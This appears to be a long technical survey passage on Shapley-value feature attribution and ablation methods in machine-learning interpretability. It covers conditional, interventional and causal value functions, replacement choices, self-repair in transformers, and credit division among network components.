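Aas, Jullum and Løland, in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), took the conditional average as the right target and looked for better ways to estimate it. Averaging over matching applicants in the raw data works poorly. If no two applicants have the same income, only one applicant matches the income in question, and the average is that applicant's own output. If every feature has this problem, v(S) equals f(x) for every group except the empty one, and all features receive equal shares regardless of the model. Aas and colleagues instead drew absent features from a fitted normal distribution, a more flexible Gaussian copula, or an empirical conditional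 distribution, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recount in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*.

The main reason to take this trouble is that interventional averages use inputs that can't exist. Rozenfeld, who still favours these averages, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's licence. Frye and colleagues show images of handwritten digits that look like noise because pixels from other digits have been spliced in. Models aren't trained to produce sensible outputs for such inputs, but those outputs still enter the average.

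Frye and colleagues tested the consequences on artificial data with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features read the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features received the five largest attributions. Interventional explanations were wrong about a quarter of the time with minimal noise and two thirds of the time with the most noise, while conditional explanations were wrong far less often. Splicing caused the interventional errors by mixing readings of 0 with readings of 1. The detector flagged these mixtures as outliers, but the analysis itself had created them.

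This benchmark favours the conditional rule from the start because it defines the correct answer by what is unusual about the point, not by how the detector works. But someone who receives an outlier alert probably wants to know what is unusual about the point.

Interventional values can also hide a bias. Suppose a model uses gender, and its other features determine gender exactly. A developer can replace gender in the model's formula with a prediction from those features. Every real person gets the same decision, but the new model doesn't read the gender field, so gender's interventional value is zero. Frye and colleagues did something similar with a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They fine-tuned it to depend less on the field for sex. The new network made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, and the interventional value of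 sex fell to zero, while the conditional values of the two networks stayed similar.

From this point of view, giving credit to an unused feature is useful. Frye and colleagues describe conditional values as measuring dependence on the information in a feature, whichever features the model gets it from. They also show that for a model that predicts perfectly, v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the features in S, so each feature's share reflects how well it predicts the outcome. To check this, they predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and divided the gains in accuracy among the features. The result agreed with the conditional values of one model trained on all ten.

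But conditional values cannot show how the information reached the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using a health survey of 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index, which still received conditional credit because it is correlated with the features the model did use. Likewise, a positive share for gender could mean that a model uses gender directly, reconstructs it from other fields, or uses something legitimate that differs between men and women.

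Rozenfeld considers impossible inputs a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which better methods might reduce. The interventional value is well defined for any given network, because the network returns some output even for a 15-year-old driver. But networks from two training runs may agree on all real inputs and still return different outputs on impossible ones, so the value can depend on accidents of training. Whether that matters depends on how people will use the model. If income and credit history may be less closely correlated among next year's applicants, the model's behaviour on unusual combinations is worth knowing, but there seems to be little reason to care about its behaviour on impossible ones.

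### Objections to both

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22" and conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. They repeat the objection about impossible inputs and also show that conditional values depend on which features the analyst chooses to list.

Suppose f = xA·xB, where the two features are independent, average zero and both equal 1 on the input being explained. Neither feature alone moves the expected output from 0, and together they move it to 1, so each receives ½. Now add a feature C that is always identical to B. A receives all the credit in the four of six possible orders where it isn't added first, so its share rises to ⅔. B and C receive ⅙ each. The model's predictions haven't changed, but B and its copy together receive ⅓, less than the ½ B had alone. Two auditors could therefore report different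 shares for A because one of them included a redundant column. Interventional values avoid this problem as long as the model ignores the copy.

Other problems arise even when the features are independent and the two rules agree. For the same product with xA = 10 and xB = 0.1, both features receive ½, though xA is a hundred times larger than xB. Kumar and colleagues prove that credit is split equally among the features in any product of independent features that average zero.

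They also consider a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average score is 0 and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so x receives a share of +2. A score of 2 is the maximum, so any change in x would lower it, but the person might conclude from the positive share that a higher x would raise it.

Sundararajan and Najmi found another oddity, which Janzing and colleagues discuss. Let f = x1 + x2, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x1 is 2 in 90% of the data and x2 is 2 in only 10%, their shares for the input (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this as a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues find the result reasonable, since the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average. On their view, the shares explain a difference from the average, and they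 look wrong mainly to a reader who expected them to describe the model alone.

### A credit model and a cancer study

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general. They advise using interventional values to be "true to the model" and conditional values to be "true to the data", and give one example of each.

In the credit example, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. For each applicant they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster under the interventional ranking.

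That result was guaranteed because, in a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, the interventional value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how much the log odds fall when feature i moves to its average. No other ranking can do better on this test. The test illustrates what interventional values measure, but it isn't independent evidence for them. Real applicants also can't change one field at a time, since finding a better job may change several at once.

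The cancer example used real gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen, Janizek and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 at every point in the list than ranking them by interventional value. When the Lasso keeps the wrong gene from a group, the true gene gets no credit under interventional values but gets some under conditional values.

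The elastic net, another form of linear regression, spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and its interventional values recovered about as many true genes as the Lasso's conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours. For scientists who use a model to study the world, changing the model may therefore be an easier remedy than changing the attribution method.

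### Restricting interventions to plausible inputs

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise. They pick a region Z where data are reasonably common, fill in absent features by the interventional rule, and discard any combination that falls outside Z:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ].

A large Z gives nearly the interventional values, while a small Z protects better against strange behaviour away from the data but makes the results depend more on the correlations between features.

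In one test, the true function was x1, and x2 had a correlation of 0.85 with x1. The restricted method wrongly ranked x2 above x1 for 4% of 500 points, the conditional rule for over 30%, and the interventional rule for none. Taufiq and colleagues then changed the function outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. After this change, the interventional rule ranked x2 first for more than half of the points, and the restricted method did so for about 10%.

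Taufiq and colleagues also built classifiers for two crime data sets that used only race on realistic inputs and switched to two irrelevant columns on unrealistic ones. Dylan Slack and colleagues had used this trick in 2020 to fool explanation software. Under the interventional rule, an irrelevant column ranked first more often than race. The conditional rule failed in the same way, because Taufiq and colleagues had made the irrelevant columns correlate with race. The restricted method ranked race first for most people and never ranked an irrelevant column first.

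The compromise doesn't help when two features always have the same value. Suppose x1 and x2 are both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and f = x1. When the analyst sets x2 to 1 and draws x1 freely, half of the draws have x1 = 0. The restriction discards these draws because x1 and x2 never differ in real inputs. Only x1 = 1 remains, as under the conditional rule, so the two features get equal credit. Separating them requires the model's outputs on inputs where they differ, which the method is designed to avoid.

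### Causal Shapley values

None of these rules says what would happen if an applicant's real income changed. For that question, researchers use do-Shapley values, which put Pearl's operator into the value function but apply it to the world instead of the input form:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ],

where Y is the outcome and the other features respond as they would in reality. The word "interventional" is ambiguous for this reason. Taufiq and colleagues note that Janzing and colleagues intervene on the fields of the form, while other authors who use the same notation intervene on the real features. The two agree if no feature affects any other.

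*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the differences with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. When only education is present, the interventional rule draws age and seniority from the whole workforce, as though education had no effect on seniority. The conditional rule draws them from people with the same education, which shifts both seniority and age, even though getting a degree doesn't change a person's age. The do-Shapley rule lets education affect seniority but leaves the distribution of age unchanged.

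Computing do-Shapley values requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. In the earlier example, f = x1, the features have correlation 0.9, and both equal 1. If x1 affects x2, or another variable affects both, setting x2 doesn't change x1, and the do-Shapley values are 1 and 0. If x2 affects x1 and this accounts for the whole correlation, setting x2 to 1 raises the average of x1 to 0.9, and the values are 0.55 and 0.45. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so an analyst without the graph couldn't tell which answer is right.

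Even the graph may not be enough when a hidden factor affects both a feature and the outcome. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models and a hidden factor U that averages zero. In both models, X = U. In the first, Y = X − U + noise, and in the second, Y is only noise. Since X − U is always zero in the data, the models produce identical observations, and more data cannot tell them apart, as with Koopmans's supply and demand lines. But setting X to 1 raises the average of Y to 1 in the first model and leaves it at 0 in the second.

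With 20 features there are 1,048,576 groups, and a do-Shapley value may need the effect of setting each group. An analyst could discover late in the calculation that the data do not determine one of these effects. Witter and colleagues prove that 20 checks are enough, because, given the graph, the do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable. Their proof follows an existing algorithm that decides whether a graph and observational data determine an effect. Whenever the algorithm fails for a group, it also fails for some single feature, either in the group or among the features whose every route to the outcome passes through the group.

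The theorem is consistent with the previous section, where single ablations could not reveal the effects of joint ones. If the observational data determine all the single effects, they also determine the joint effects, but the analyst still has to compute the joint effects from the data rather than from the single effects.

The theorem also does not cover perfect redundancy, because its definition of identifiability assumes that every combination of feature values has positive probability, and two features that always match violate this. If they nearly always match, the theorem applies, but the estimates would depend on the few cases in which they differ. The graph is another weak point. Witter and colleagues learned theirs from data in their experiments and leave the effect of errors in the graph to future work.

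### The debate in 2026

Researchers have not settled on one value function. Rozenfeld argued as recently as 2024 that analysts should abandon the conditional rule whenever features are correlated. Much recent work, including that of Witter and colleagues, adds causal assumptions instead of choosing between the two older rules. *cc-Shapley* (2026) says in its subtitle that measuring feature importance "needs causal context".

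In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the value function as a modelling choice that authors must report. They argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, since it amounts to asking which axioms someone prefers. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their literature search stopped at the end of 2024, so the survey is better evidence of the state of the debate then than of opinion in 2026.

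Treating the value function as a choice seems right for most of this dispute. For x1, 0.55 is the correct answer to a question about information and 1 is the correct answer to a question about the input form, so more data would not make them agree. Some parts of the dispute are factual, such as whether income affects credit history or whether a model behaves erratically on spliced inputs. For the rest, readers can interpret a Shapley value only if its author names the value function, the data that supplied the substitutes and every feature that shared the credit.

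## Choosing what replaces a removed component and whether the rest may react

An analyst who ablates a component has to choose what to put in its place, just as when leaving out an input feature. Because later components depend on the ablated component's output, the analyst also has to choose whether to let them recompute or freeze them at their values from the intact run. Each combination of choices defines a different quantity, and the values can differ severalfold for the same attention head.

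### Replacement values

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Suppose a component's activations on five prompts are 4, 4, 4, 5 and 8, the model's output equals the activation, and the analyst measures importance by the average absolute change in the output.

| Replacement | Value | Average change |
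|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 5, the average activation | 1.2 |
| Resampled | The activation on a randomly drawn prompt | 1.44 |
| Optimal | 4, the constant that changes the output least | 1 |

Most of the 5 in the first row comes from the distance between zero and the component's usual range and has little to do with the information the component carries about a particular prompt.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls all four methods total ablation because the replacement is statistically independent of the current prompt. In partial ablation, the replacement may depend on the prompt. One example is activation patching from a matched prompt, which the paper calls counterfactual ablation.

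Total ablation resembles the interventional rule for absent input features. The counterpart of the conditional rule would draw the replacement only from runs whose other activations match the current ones. Inside a network, this may remove nothing, because a head's output is a function of the residual stream it reads. If the stream matches exactly, the replacement equals the original output. Similarly, if two heads always carry the same name, matching one head's activation also determines the other's, so each appears to contribute nothing.

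Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components need. Spoofing inserts false information, as when an activation resampled from another IOI prompt brings in a different name. To reduce spoofing, they replace component A with the constant

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X with A = a), M(X) ) ],

where M is the model, X is a random prompt from the task, and L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones. No total ablation can have a lower expected loss. A random replacement's loss is an average of the losses of constants, and an average cannot be below its smallest member. Li and Janson therefore attribute any excess over this minimum to spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the optimal loss was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of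 that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation.

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation uniquely answers how well the model could have performed without the component. The minimum loss is a single number even if several constants achieve it, although the gradient descent they use may not find it exactly. An analyst might also ask how much the component does in the intact model, which is a different question. If the network has a backup, the least damaging constant may be the one that best activates it, so the optimal loss can be small even when the component does a great deal in the intact model.

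The replacement also affects which components look important. Li and Janson found a rank correlation of only 0.59 between component importance under zero ablation and under counterfactual ablation. Gong and colleagues benchmarked rankings of heads on the IOI task, where single ablation scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled outputs and 0.753 with means. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation to patching between paired prompts because patching misses any component whose activity varies between pairs but not within them. It also repeats the objection that mean ablation can put the model in states it never encounters in normal use.

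Testing a circuit involves replacing everything outside it at once, so the choice of replacement can determine the result. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the band of inputs they were extracted from than on other bands. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and models with at least 410 million parameters got fewer than 0.4% of answers right. Optimising the constants used as replacements does not resolve the choice either, since *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that the benefits depended on the circuit and the task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead uses the same set of heads throughout and reports how its effect varies between removal and two directions of patching. Reporting this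 variation is probably better practice when the research question does not determine a single replacement.

### Total and direct effects

Let Y(x) be the logit of interest on prompt x, a′ the replacement for component A, and m(x) the values of all the other components in the intact run. Using Pearl's do-notation, the two standard effects are

total effect: TE = Y(x | do(A = a′)) − Y(x)

direct effect: DE = Y(x | do(A = a′, M = m(x))) − Y(x).

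The total effect is the change in the model's output when the analyst replaces a component and lets later components recompute. It shows what the model would output without the component, so it suits someone who plans to prune or edit the model. For the direct effect, the analyst freezes everything else, so only the component's own addition to the final sum changes. This shows how much of the original output came directly from the component. If the replacement adds nothing towards the answer and the analyst also holds the final rescaling factor fixed, the direct effect equals the component's direct logit attribution with the sign reversed.

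A component's direct effect can be near zero when its total effect is large, and vice versa. McGrath and colleagues found that early attention layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects, because they act by changing what later layers compute. The S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit likewise act by influencing the name mover heads.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the two effects:

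self-repair = TE − DE.

In one example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. After the ablation, the other components add 0.3 more than they did in the intact run. This increase is the self-repair, calculated as −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy network to illustrate two different ways this gap can arise. One part of the network writes x, another writes f, and the output is x + f. In the table, x is normally 10 and the analyst replaces it with 0.

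| Mechanism | f before | Output before | f after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f always cancels x | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup: f acts only if x is missing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In both rows the total effect is 0, the direct effect is −10 and the self-repair is 10, so the analyst cannot tell from the total and direct effects alone which mechanism is present. The analyst also needs to know what f was contributing before the ablation.

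### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of each layer in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

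Two responses accounted for the difference. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more, as layer 20 did in one example when attention layer 18 was ablated. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less after an ablation. After ablations at middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

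The balance shifted with depth. The direct effect and the response were most tightly related at layer 23, where the response explained 92% of the variance in later layers' changes. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs erasing less. So even in the study that named the Hydra effect, much of the compensation was a weakening of opposition already present in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They resampled each head in the language model Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the experiment on other models. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing a head that had supported the correct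 token raised that token's logit.

Individual neurons account for part of the repair. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the pair adds 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens where one head's repair was strongest.

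### The share due to normalisation

Another part of self-repair comes from arithmetic. The factor S by which the model divides its final total is proportional to the total's size. If removing a head shrinks the total, the new factor S′ is smaller, and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel, nothing else can react, and Rushing and Nanda derive

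change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · DE.

For example, if the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5, because the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. They describe the figure as rough, and they had to cap the fractions between 0 and 100% because the values were so erratic.

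The two choices interact here because the replacement value affects the rescaling. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the normalisation factor shrank on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the factor. Freezing it while letting heads and MLPs recompute gives a third quantity, between the total and direct effects. This quantity is a reasonable choice for studying how other components respond, but it does not measure how deleting the head would change the model's output.

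### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single clean explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it largely has one, but that the explanation is hard to see with ordinary ablations because the amount of a component's signal they remove isn't controlled.

In the main experiments, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false twin that differs only in the fact asserted. In four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), a "core" of one or two neurons accounts for much of the verdict. Setting the core to the value it takes on the twin removes 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers.

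Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the twin, and m the midpoint between them. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

a(λ) = m + λ(a − a′)/2,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the twin's value. Any replacement v corresponds to a dose:

λ(v) = 2(v − m)/(a − a′).

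Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its twin, so m = 4. Zero ablation then has a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. If the data set's mean activation is 5, mean ablation has a dose of +0.5 and removes only half of the signal. For another pair, with activations of 4.5 and 3.5, the same mean has a dose of +2 and strengthens the signal instead of removing it. With real data, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. Resampling from the same task gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1 with about equal probability, depending on whether the other prompt is true or false.

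The next step is to measure how later parts of the model respond. For each later direction r (a neuron, or one direction in which a head or MLP writes), Ahmad and colleagues hold the core at dose λ and replace r's activation with the value it takes on the twin, where the core receives the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the margin, E_r(λ), is r's contribution. A positive value means that r supports the right verdict, and a negative value that r works against it. For doses between −1 and 1, they find that approximately

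E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ.

own_r is what r contributes when the core is neutral, and γ_r is how strongly r responds to the core. If γ_r is negative, r's contribution rises as the core's signal falls, and r is called a counterweight. If γ_r is positive, r passes the signal on and is called a relay.

One neuron in Qwen has own_r ≈ −1.79 and γ_r ≈ −1.16. On the fitted line, it contributes −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the core neutral and −0.63 with the core reversed. It opposes the right verdict in all three cases, but less strongly after the core is changed. A study that neutralised the core and recorded only changes would report that the neuron had added 1.16 to the right verdict, which would make it seem that the neuron had started to support that verdict.

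Recording the neuron's level before and after would correct that mistake, but it would not show whether the neuron responds linearly or like a switch, because two points fit both. The neuron might stay at −2.95 until the core's signal drops below some threshold and then jump to −1.79. At λ = ½, a straight line predicts −2.37, while a switch with a threshold below ½ predicts −2.95. Only an intermediate dose can distinguish them, and an ordinary deletion gives one dose per prompt, which the analyst did not choose.

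Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Coupling strength also correlated with how closely a direction's input weights aligned with what the core writes, but the alignment did not predict the sign. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they audited. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping in the twin's value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deletion does.

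They ran the same test on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten heads within reach, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, one of the two heads that lower the right answer's logit, had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest. Five of the other six were backup name movers. Of the remaining three heads, two showed no clear response, and head 11.10 had a curved response. The curve became a straight line when they also controlled head 10.7, which suggests that 11.10 had been responding to the core largely through 10.7.

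### How far the dose law reaches

A negative slope is weaker evidence of opposition than the word "counterweight" suggests. One attention direction in Mistral has own_r = 0.302 and γ_r = −0.083, so on the fitted line it supports the right verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.39 with the core reversed. Its support shrinks as the core's signal grows, and in that sense it opposes the signal, but it never opposes the right verdict. Many people would call such a part a backup that was already working. The dose experiments cast doubt only on the idea that these parts were idle or that they switch on suddenly.

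The held-out doses also lie between the fitted ones, so they test whether the response is smooth more than whether it is exactly linear. Linear interpolation between neighbouring measurements predicted the held-out responses better than the law did, and so did a quadratic curve. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law usually fails. Zero and mean ablation often fall outside the range where the law holds. For head 9.6 in the IOI circuit, mean ablation fell outside this range on 40% of prompt pairs.

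Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is not an estimate for whole models. They studied only one-word verdicts and a single name-completion task. The IOI result depends partly on the intact run. Without it, two reachable heads no longer had reliable slopes, and one head that the intervention could not reach gained one. They also say their work does not rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation.

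*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that opposition is common in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The opposition emerged during pretraining, and its strength grew roughly in proportion to the size of the previous layer's output, as the dose law would suggest.

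The two findings may concern different mechanisms. Patrawala and colleagues found the pattern between adjacent layers but not, on average, between more distant ones, whereas one of the counterweights in Gemma is ten layers after the first core neuron. They also didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, the model family that contains the IOI circuit. Standing opposition therefore seems to be a common source of apparent self-repair, but it may not be the only one.

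### Ablation and retraining

The trained weights stay fixed in all these experiments. In papers that propose new architectures, "ablation" often means training a second network without the component and comparing it with the original. Tian (2026) found in *Beyond receptive fields* that the results of these two methods can differ by about an order of magnitude.

Tian studied convolutional networks that label each of 4,096 positions along a chromosome by ancestral population. A convolution reads only a window of nearby positions, so designers add blocks that widen the window. On simulated genomes, removing these blocks from trained networks lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, but networks trained without them did only 4.2 points worse than the full networks, a ratio of 8.3. On real human genomes, the losses were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1.

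The normalisation layers explain this. In these networks they compute averages over the whole sequence, which give every position a summary of distant ones even if its convolutions have a narrow window. Each block contains normalisation layers, so removing the blocks also removes part of this second route for distant information, and the remaining weights cannot make up for the loss. A network trained without the blocks learns to obtain the summary from the normalisation layers it still has. When Tian used normalisation that did not average along the sequence at test time, the ratio fell to between 1.1 and 1.3.

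Ablation with and without retraining also led to different conclusions about task difficulty. In a milder version of the test, ablation alone suggested that networks relied more on the long-range blocks as the task got harder, because the share of above-chance accuracy that survived removal fell from 79% to 28%. With retraining, it fell only from 97% to 90%.

The ratios should not be carried over to language models, because transformers normally compute their normalisation separately at each position and so lack this particular route. But the difference between the two quantities is general. Let f be the trained network, f without C the same network after the analyst removes component C, and g a network trained without C from the start:

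loss by ablation = accuracy(f) − accuracy(f without C)

loss by retraining = accuracy(f) − average accuracy(g).

The average in the second line is over training runs with different random starting points. Ablation measures how much one finished network relies on C, while retraining tests whether the training process needs C to reach a good solution. Once the analyst has fixed the replacement and the test data, the weights of f determine the ablation result. The retraining result also depends on the training data and procedure, so the weights alone are not enough to determine it. An engineer deciding whether to include a block in the next model needs the retraining result, and someone who wants to know what the present model depends on needs the ablation result.

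## Dividing credit among components

Once an analyst has chosen a replacement value and decided whether later components may recompute, removing any set of components gives one output. The analyst can measure the outputs for as many sets as time allows. To turn these outputs into a score for each component, researchers usually use a rule designed for sharing money.

### Components as players

The Shapley value divides credit among components such as neurons or attention heads. For any set S of components, let v(S) be the network's output, or its accuracy, when the analyst leaves S intact and ablates every other component. A component's Shapley value is the change in v(S) when that component is added to S, averaged over all orders in which the components can be added.

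The practice of treating a system's parts as players in a game comes from biology. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) describes experiments that disable several elements at once as a game, in which a group's worth is the system's performance with only that group intact. This approach is called multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) applies it to all the neurons and connections of an artificial network. It compares fair shares of credit to shares of a common office's energy bill, where the heaviest user should pay the most and someone who used nothing should pay nothing.

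In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a unit that responds to one pattern anywhere in the image. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters destroyed the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They also used the scores to find filters responsible for biased predictions in facial recognition, and removed those filters as a quick repair.

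Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used the method to see how concentrated a computation is. They trained classifiers with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then removed the 40 neurons with the highest scores. Accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in those trained without one.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the output for every group of components, so researchers usually average over a random sample of orderings of the components instead. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* (2025), for example, uses 1,000 orderings for each node. A larger sample reduces the error, but the difficulties described below remain even with exact values.

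### Three networks with equal shares

Suppose a network has two components, a and b, and the analyst has measured its output for every combination. The table shows three possible results.

| Components present | OR | AND | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a alone | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| b alone | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either component is enough in the OR network, the AND network needs both, and each component supplies half of the output in the ADD network. An analyst could summarise a's role in several ways:

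gain alone = v(a) − v(neither)

removal cost = v(both) − v(b)

interaction = v(both) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

| Summary for a | OR | AND | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain alone | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Removal cost | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ |

With two components, the Shapley value of each is the average of the output it adds on its own and the output lost when it is removed from the full network. This average is ½ for both a and b in all three networks. Yet deleting a would remove none of the output in the OR network, half of it in the ADD network and all of it in the AND network, so the effect of a deletion can't be predicted from the Shapley values.

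These networks are three members of a larger family. If each component alone produces t and both together produce 1, each share is

½·t + ½·(1 − t) = ½,

whatever t is. The number t measures how redundant the components are, and it cancels out of the Shapley value.

### What a list of shares leaves out

With more components, a game can change in many more ways without changing any component's share. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) describes a game with n players as a point in a space of 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions, one for the worth of each non-empty group. The Shapley formula converts these 2ⁿ − 1 numbers into n shares by taking weighted sums, so the game can change in 2ⁿ − 1 − n independent directions without changing any share. For two components there is one such direction, the t above. For ten components there are 1,023 − 10 =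 1,013, so any shares an analyst reports for ten heads fit a 1,013-dimensional family of games.

Reporting other linear, symmetric scores alongside the Shapley values adds only limited information. A score is linear if it is a weighted sum of outputs, and symmetric if renaming the components changes only the names attached to the scores. The gain from a component alone, the loss from removing it and its Shapley value all meet both conditions. Kiang (2026), in *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players*, uses a 1985 result by Kleinberg and Weiss to describe which part of a game such scores can reflect. For each group size, they depend only on the average output of groups of that size and on how the average changes for groups that contain a given component. With n components, these averages provide n + (n − 1)² independent numbers. For ten components, that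 is 91 of the game's 1,023 dimensions, and no symmetric linear score reflects the other 932.

Two networks, each with components a, b, c and d, illustrate the consequences. The first works if a and b are both present or if c and d are. The second works if a and c are both present or if b and d are. Each network therefore contains two redundant circuits of two components. In both networks, no component works alone, each component belongs to exactly one working pair, and every group of three works. Any symmetric linear score must therefore be the same for all four components and in both networks. The Shapley values, for instance, are all ¼. Yet removing a and c stops the first network from working and has no effect on the second.

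The table of outputs still contains the information, and scores for pairs of components can recover some of it. *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory* (2015) suggests that the ignored part of a game could contribute to payoffs for pairs, triples and larger groups. Here, the output with only a and b present is enough to tell the two networks apart.

### Symmetry as a normalisation

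Shapley's axioms yield exactly one answer for each game, though many games share the same answer. The usual proof of uniqueness, which Gevaert and Saeys give, starts with games in which the output is 1 if every member of some group R is present and 0 otherwise. Components outside R add nothing, so they receive nothing. By efficiency, the members of R share the whole 1, and by symmetry they share it equally. All other games are weighted sums of games like these, so linearity fixes the shares in those games too.

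To see how much depends on symmetry, suppose we drop it and give a the share q in the AND network, leaving 1 − q for b. The OR network's outputs equal those of a network that needs only a, plus those of one that needs only b, minus those of the AND network. Linearity then requires

a's share in OR = 1 − q

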